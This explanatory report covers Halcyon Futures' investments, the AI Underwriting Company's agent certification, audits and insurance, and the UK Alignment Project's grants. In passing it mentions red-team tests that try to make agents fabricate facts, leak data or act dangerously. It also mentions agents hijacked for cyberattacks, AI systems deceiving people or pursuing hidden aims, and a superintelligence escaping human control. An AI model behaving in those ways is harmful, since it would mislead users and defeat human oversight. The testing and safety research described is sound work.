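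Advisers can also have conflicts of interest. McCormick says that when he is stuck on an investment, the people he turns to include leaders of alignment research at Anthropic, which has invested in Goodfire. A lab may also be a customer of a company the fund is considering, or be building a competing tool. But these advisers know what labs need, and excluding them would leave McCormick, who is not an AI researcher, with worse information. A more practical rule would be for advisers to disclose when their employer has an interest in a company and stay out of that decision. Halcyon may already do this privately, but McCormick didn't mention it when he described how he uses the board.

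## The other organizations it has backed, and the UK Alignment Project

In October 2025, McCormick told The Delphi Podcast that Halcyon had started 16 organizations and companies in two years and helped them raise about $250 million. A later version of his profile, which Founder Lodge reproduces, gives the figures as "20+" and "$300m+ in follow-on funding". Follow-on funding comes from others after an organization's first backer, so most of this money came from venture firms, companies and donors other than Halcyon. The nonprofit itself spent less than $2 million in 2023 and 2024 combined.

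By October 2025 Goodfire had raised $57 million and the AI Underwriting Company, an insurance startup, had raised $15 million, together 29% of the quarter billion dollars McCormick cited. He didn't break down the rest. The secret company building secure data centers may have raised some of it, if he counts that company among the 16. He said well-known venture funds were backing it.

Those two companies have since raised another $190 million. Goodfire raised $150 million in February 2026, and The CODEW's *Startup Funding Watch* (2026) reported in September that the AI Underwriting Company had raised $40 million. Adding this to the October 2025 figure gives about $440 million, and the two companies raised 60% of it. McCormick probably wrote "$300m+" before Goodfire's February round, since that round alone would have taken the total to about $400 million. The average across the 20 organizations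 is $22 million, but a typical one has probably raised much less.

### Started, funded or only invested in

Halcyon's closest known ties are with Goodfire and the AI Underwriting Company. It gave a founder of each a career transition grant before the company existed, and McCormick says it later invested in both.

He also says Halcyon has started many nonprofits, which he describes as research organizations, policy groups and public communication efforts. These are harder to trace than companies because startup databases record investments, not donations. Tax data list the three groups that received grants in 2024, but a grant doesn't mean Halcyon helped start the recipient.

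Halcyon seems only to have bought a stake in a third group of companies. Halcyon Ventures has backed at least 13 companies, according to Granted AI. McCormick's profile at The Network Search lists six investments, though it mixes the fund's investments with earlier ones. Besides Goodfire, they are Gray Swan and Haize Labs, which test AI systems for weaknesses; Softmax, which does alignment research; Musubi, which helps online platforms catch abuse and fraud; and Lucid Computing.

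Startup databases list two more companies as backed by Halcyon. Founder Lodge lists it as an investor in Asymmetric Security's pre-seed round, and Fundable lists it as an investor in Red Queen Bio, a biosecurity company. Both name the nonprofit, Halcyon Futures, as the investor, but Fundable also calls it a venture capital firm, so Fundable may not distinguish between the nonprofit and the fund.

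An investment is much weaker evidence of Halcyon's influence than a founding grant. A startup can have a dozen investors, and any of these companies might exist without Halcyon's check.

Lucid Computing is an example of what the fund looks for. When a cloud provider promises to keep a customer's data in Europe, the customer usually has only a contract to rely on. According to Nexithon Technologies' *Lucid Computing's $13M Bet* (2026), Lucid sells a cryptographic receipt as evidence of where an AI model ran. The underlying technique, hardware attestation, generally relies on a secret key inside the chip. The chip uses the key to sign a statement about itself, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the statement is genuine.

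Lucid has 15 employees and closed a $13 million seed round on November 4, 2026. Its business depends partly on whether regulators start to demand this kind of proof. Similar technology could also help governments verify an agreement to pause AI, but that is harder because a government that owns the chips can take them apart. If it extracts a key, it may be able to forge receipts.

### The AI Underwriting Company

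McCormick called the AI Underwriting Company (AIUC) "a perfect example" of how markets can reward safety. Its chief executive, Rune Kvist, had been exploring insurance and was deciding what to do next when Halcyon gave him a career transition grant.

*Who covers the damage when an AI agent goes rogue?* (Goldman, 2025) reports that Kvist was Anthropic's first product and go-to-market hire in 2022. His co-founder Rajiv Dattani had been a McKinsey partner working with insurers and then chief operating officer of METR, a nonprofit that tests leading AI models. The third founder, Brandon Wang, had started a consumer underwriting business and seems to be the only one who came from outside AI. Halcyon's grant may have given Kvist time to develop the idea, but unlike Eric Ho of Goodfire, he didn't need anyone to bring him into AI.

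Nat Friedman, a former chief executive of GitHub, led the $15 million seed round. Goldman reported that Friedman had watched customers hesitate to use GitHub's AI coding assistant because of legal risks, so he spent about two years looking for a company that would insure AI. A single 90-minute pitch from AIUC convinced him. Good founders for this idea were apparently harder to find than money, which supports McCormick's view of what the field lacks.

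AIUC combines a standard, an audit and an insurance policy. The standard, AIUC-1, lists more than 50 requirements for AI agents, meaning AI systems that act without constant supervision. It draws on the EU's AI Act, the US government's guidance on managing AI risk, and a catalog of known attacks on AI systems. Kvist compares it to SOC 2, a security certification that helps young software companies win the trust of large customers.

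For the audit, an accredited firm collects evidence and writes a report, while AIUC runs the technical tests. Testers try to make the agent invent facts, leak data or do something dangerous. ElevenLabs, which makes AI voice agents, says its agents went through 5,835 tests in 14 risk categories. AIUC repeats these tests every quarter between annual audits.

ElevenLabs then got an insurance policy that TBPN Digest's *AIUC launches the world's first AI insurance policy with ElevenLabs* (2026) describes as the first for an AI agent. It covers data leaks and financial losses from hallucinations (false statements an AI presents as fact). AIUC claims in Coverager's *Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company raises $15 million* that its policies cover losses of up to $50 million and that established insurers back them.

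Insurance Journal (2025) reported that the audit results affect both the price of the insurance and whether AIUC offers it. As an invented example, suppose a company sells a customer service agent with a policy that pays $1 million if the agent causes a serious loss. The insurer estimates from the audit that there is a 4% chance of this each year, so it expects to pay out $40,000 a year. It adds 50% for costs and profit, and charges $60,000. The company then stops the agent from promising refunds that don't exist, which cuts the risk to 1%. The expected payout falls to $10,000 and the premium to $15,000, saving the company $45,000 a year. If the fix costs $30,000 a year, the company is $15,000 better off, not counting any new customers it wins.

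Even without insurance, the company would have had some reason to fix the agent, since lawsuits are expensive. But a startup might go bankrupt before it could pay $1 million, or might not know that the risk was as high as 4%. With insurance, it has to pay for that risk this year, through its premium.

This works only if the tests can distinguish a safe agent from a risky one. If they can't, the insurer has to charge both companies a price in between, perhaps $37,500, and the fix doesn't save anyone money.

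### Can buyers trust the certificate?

In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, the security executive Lenny Zeltser is cautious about the certificate. AIUC writes the standard, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance. Zeltser compares this to credit rating agencies, which took fees from the companies they rated and gave inflated ratings before the 2008 financial crisis.

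AIUC's founders answer that they have a strong reason to be strict, because AIUC would directly bear losses on certified agents. That reason is weaker if the partner insurers pay most of the claims. AIUC would then risk losing commissions and its reputation, which would hurt less than paying the claims itself.

Zeltser also notes that AIUC-1 doesn't define "AI agent", so the company seeking a certificate decides which of its products, tools and data the audit covers. The company also chooses its own auditor. In the parts of the standard called Safety and Society, a company can meet requirements that call for judgment with documents alone. Judging by their names, these parts are the closest to McCormick's concerns, so a certificate could be weakest on the risks that worry him most. Still, Zeltser considers a certificate useful evidence that someone has tested an agent for risks specific to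 agents, which older certifications don't cover.

Demand for this kind of insurance is probably growing, partly because ordinary insurers are pulling back. Allen (2026), in *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, proposes four government interventions to help build an American market for AI insurance. Rosanes (2026), in *Cowbell launches standalone AI agent liability policy for SMEs*, reports that more standard business policies are excluding AI, and in November 2026 the insurer Cowbell began selling separate cover for smaller businesses. Competition should lower prices, but it could also weaken the reward for safety if a company that fails one insurer's audit can buy a policy from a less strict insurer.

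Kvist predicted in 2025 that insurance for AI agents would be a $500 billion market by 2030. That would be bigger than today's entire cybersecurity industry, and it seems very optimistic for a product most large insurers are still wary of.

### Seat belts and catastrophes

McCormick's main historical argument for AIUC, that carmakers put in seat belts because the insurance industry insisted, doesn't fit American history well. Carmakers made front lap belts standard in the mid-1960s, after several states had passed laws requiring them. Congress passed the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act in 1966, and federal rules required belts in new cars from 1968. Even then, most drivers didn't wear them until states began requiring it in the 1980s.

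Insurers later had a clearer role in making cars safer, which went beyond pricing policies to testing cars and fighting for regulation. When the Reagan administration dropped a rule requiring airbags or automatic seat belts, State Farm sued, and in 1983 the Supreme Court ruled that the government had not properly justified its decision. Insurers also fund the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, whose crash tests put pressure on carmakers.

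Kvist told Goldman that regulation is "hard to get right" and that AI companies are already backing away from voluntary promises, so he sees insurance as a third option. The seat belt story suggests that insurance works better alongside regulation than in place of it. His example of UL Labs, which grew out of the insurance industry to test electric appliances, is a better precedent for AIUC.

Catastrophes are a bigger problem. Insurance works best when losses are common enough to measure and mostly independent, as house fires are. But thousands of businesses may use agents that run on the same AI model, and a single flaw in that model could lead all of them to file claims in the same week.

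The cap on a policy also keeps most of the cost of a disaster out of the premium. Suppose, again with invented odds, that an agent has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of causing $10 billion of harm, which averages $1 million a year. An insurer that pays at most $50 million expects to lose only $5,000 a year, so it adds very little to the premium for this risk. The other 99.5% of the expected harm falls on people outside the contract, and the agent's maker gets almost no discount for preventing it. If a superintelligence escaped human control, insurance might not compensate anyone, because there might be no survivors.

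Governments have dealt with a similar problem in nuclear power. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 and its later amendments, American nuclear operators buy private insurance and share the cost of a larger accident, up to a legal limit. A similar system could make AI developers bear more of the cost of a disaster, but AIUC can't create one by selling policies, because it would take a law.

AIUC is therefore best suited to everyday harms such as leaks and false promises. It might also reduce larger risks indirectly, since an agent that resists attempts to steal customer data may be harder to hijack for a cyberattack. But in The Cognitive Revolution's *Underwriting Superintelligence*, Kvist and Dattani present their plan as a way to speed up businesses' adoption of AI. For someone who thinks AI is already moving too fast, AIUC has to prevent a fair amount of serious harm to justify that faster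 adoption.

### The Alignment Project

Research on controlling future AI systems has few paying customers, so much of it depends on governments and donors. The UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project is one of the larger attempts to fund it. The program began in July 2025 with over £15 million. In February 2026, the institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* announced 60 grants and another £12 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. That brought the total to £27 million.

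Grants in the first round ranged from £50,000 to £1 million, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project*. If the whole £27 million went to the 60 projects, the average was about £450,000. The program can also offer advice from the institute's alignment researchers and cloud computing, which matters because many academics can't afford to run experiments on large models. Private funders may invest in projects that could become companies.

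More than 800 applications came from 466 institutions in 42 countries. The institute shortlisted 101 and helped those applicants improve their plans and budgets before expert reviewers assessed the full proposals. About one application in 13 succeeded.

One grantee, LawZero, is a nonprofit founded by the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio. It is building a system called Scientist AI, in which one part proposes hypotheses and another checks them. The two communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow the reasoning. LawZero trains the checker to have as little agency as possible, to reduce the risk that it will deceive people or pursue hidden aims. The system also tracks where its information came from and how much to trust it.

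Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT are applying the economics of incentives and information to AI. One of their questions is what an AI system should remember. Unlike people, an AI can be built to forget on command, which may give developers a way to shape its behavior that has no equivalent in human institutions.

At Stanford, Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli are working on the optimizer, the procedure that adjusts a model's internal numbers during training. Today's optimizers produce strong models, but researchers can't easily predict which of many possible solutions they will settle on. The team's method follows a known probability distribution, which should make the result easier to predict. The team plans to test the method at a meaningful scale and see whether greater predictability helps them steer a model toward safer behavior.

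A venture fund would have trouble backing most of this work. For example, an economist's theory of what machines should forget may be valuable to every AI lab but never earn its author any money.

The UK AI Security Institute said in February that applications for the Alignment Project's next round would open in the summer. It now says on the project's website that applications are closed and that it is "unlikely to run a similar program in 2026". It still expects to offer other academic grants.

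Halcyon Futures has been a named backer of the UK Alignment Project since its launch, alongside Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, Schmidt Sciences and several public bodies. Its ties to the UK AI Security Institute may have helped, since McCormick says founders of the institute sit on his advisory board. Halcyon's contribution is not public. The institute describes the backers as governments, industry, venture capital and philanthropic funders, and Halcyon could be either of the last two. It may have given money to the project's shared fund, offered to invest in companies that come out of the research, or both.

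Any cash gift from Halcyon was probably a small part of the £27 million. Its nonprofit had $3.35 million (roughly £2.5 million) in assets at the end of 2024, less than a tenth of that total, although new donations in 2025 could have let it give more. Halcyon can fairly claim to have supported the program before OpenAI and Microsoft joined, but there is no basis for crediting it with any particular grant.
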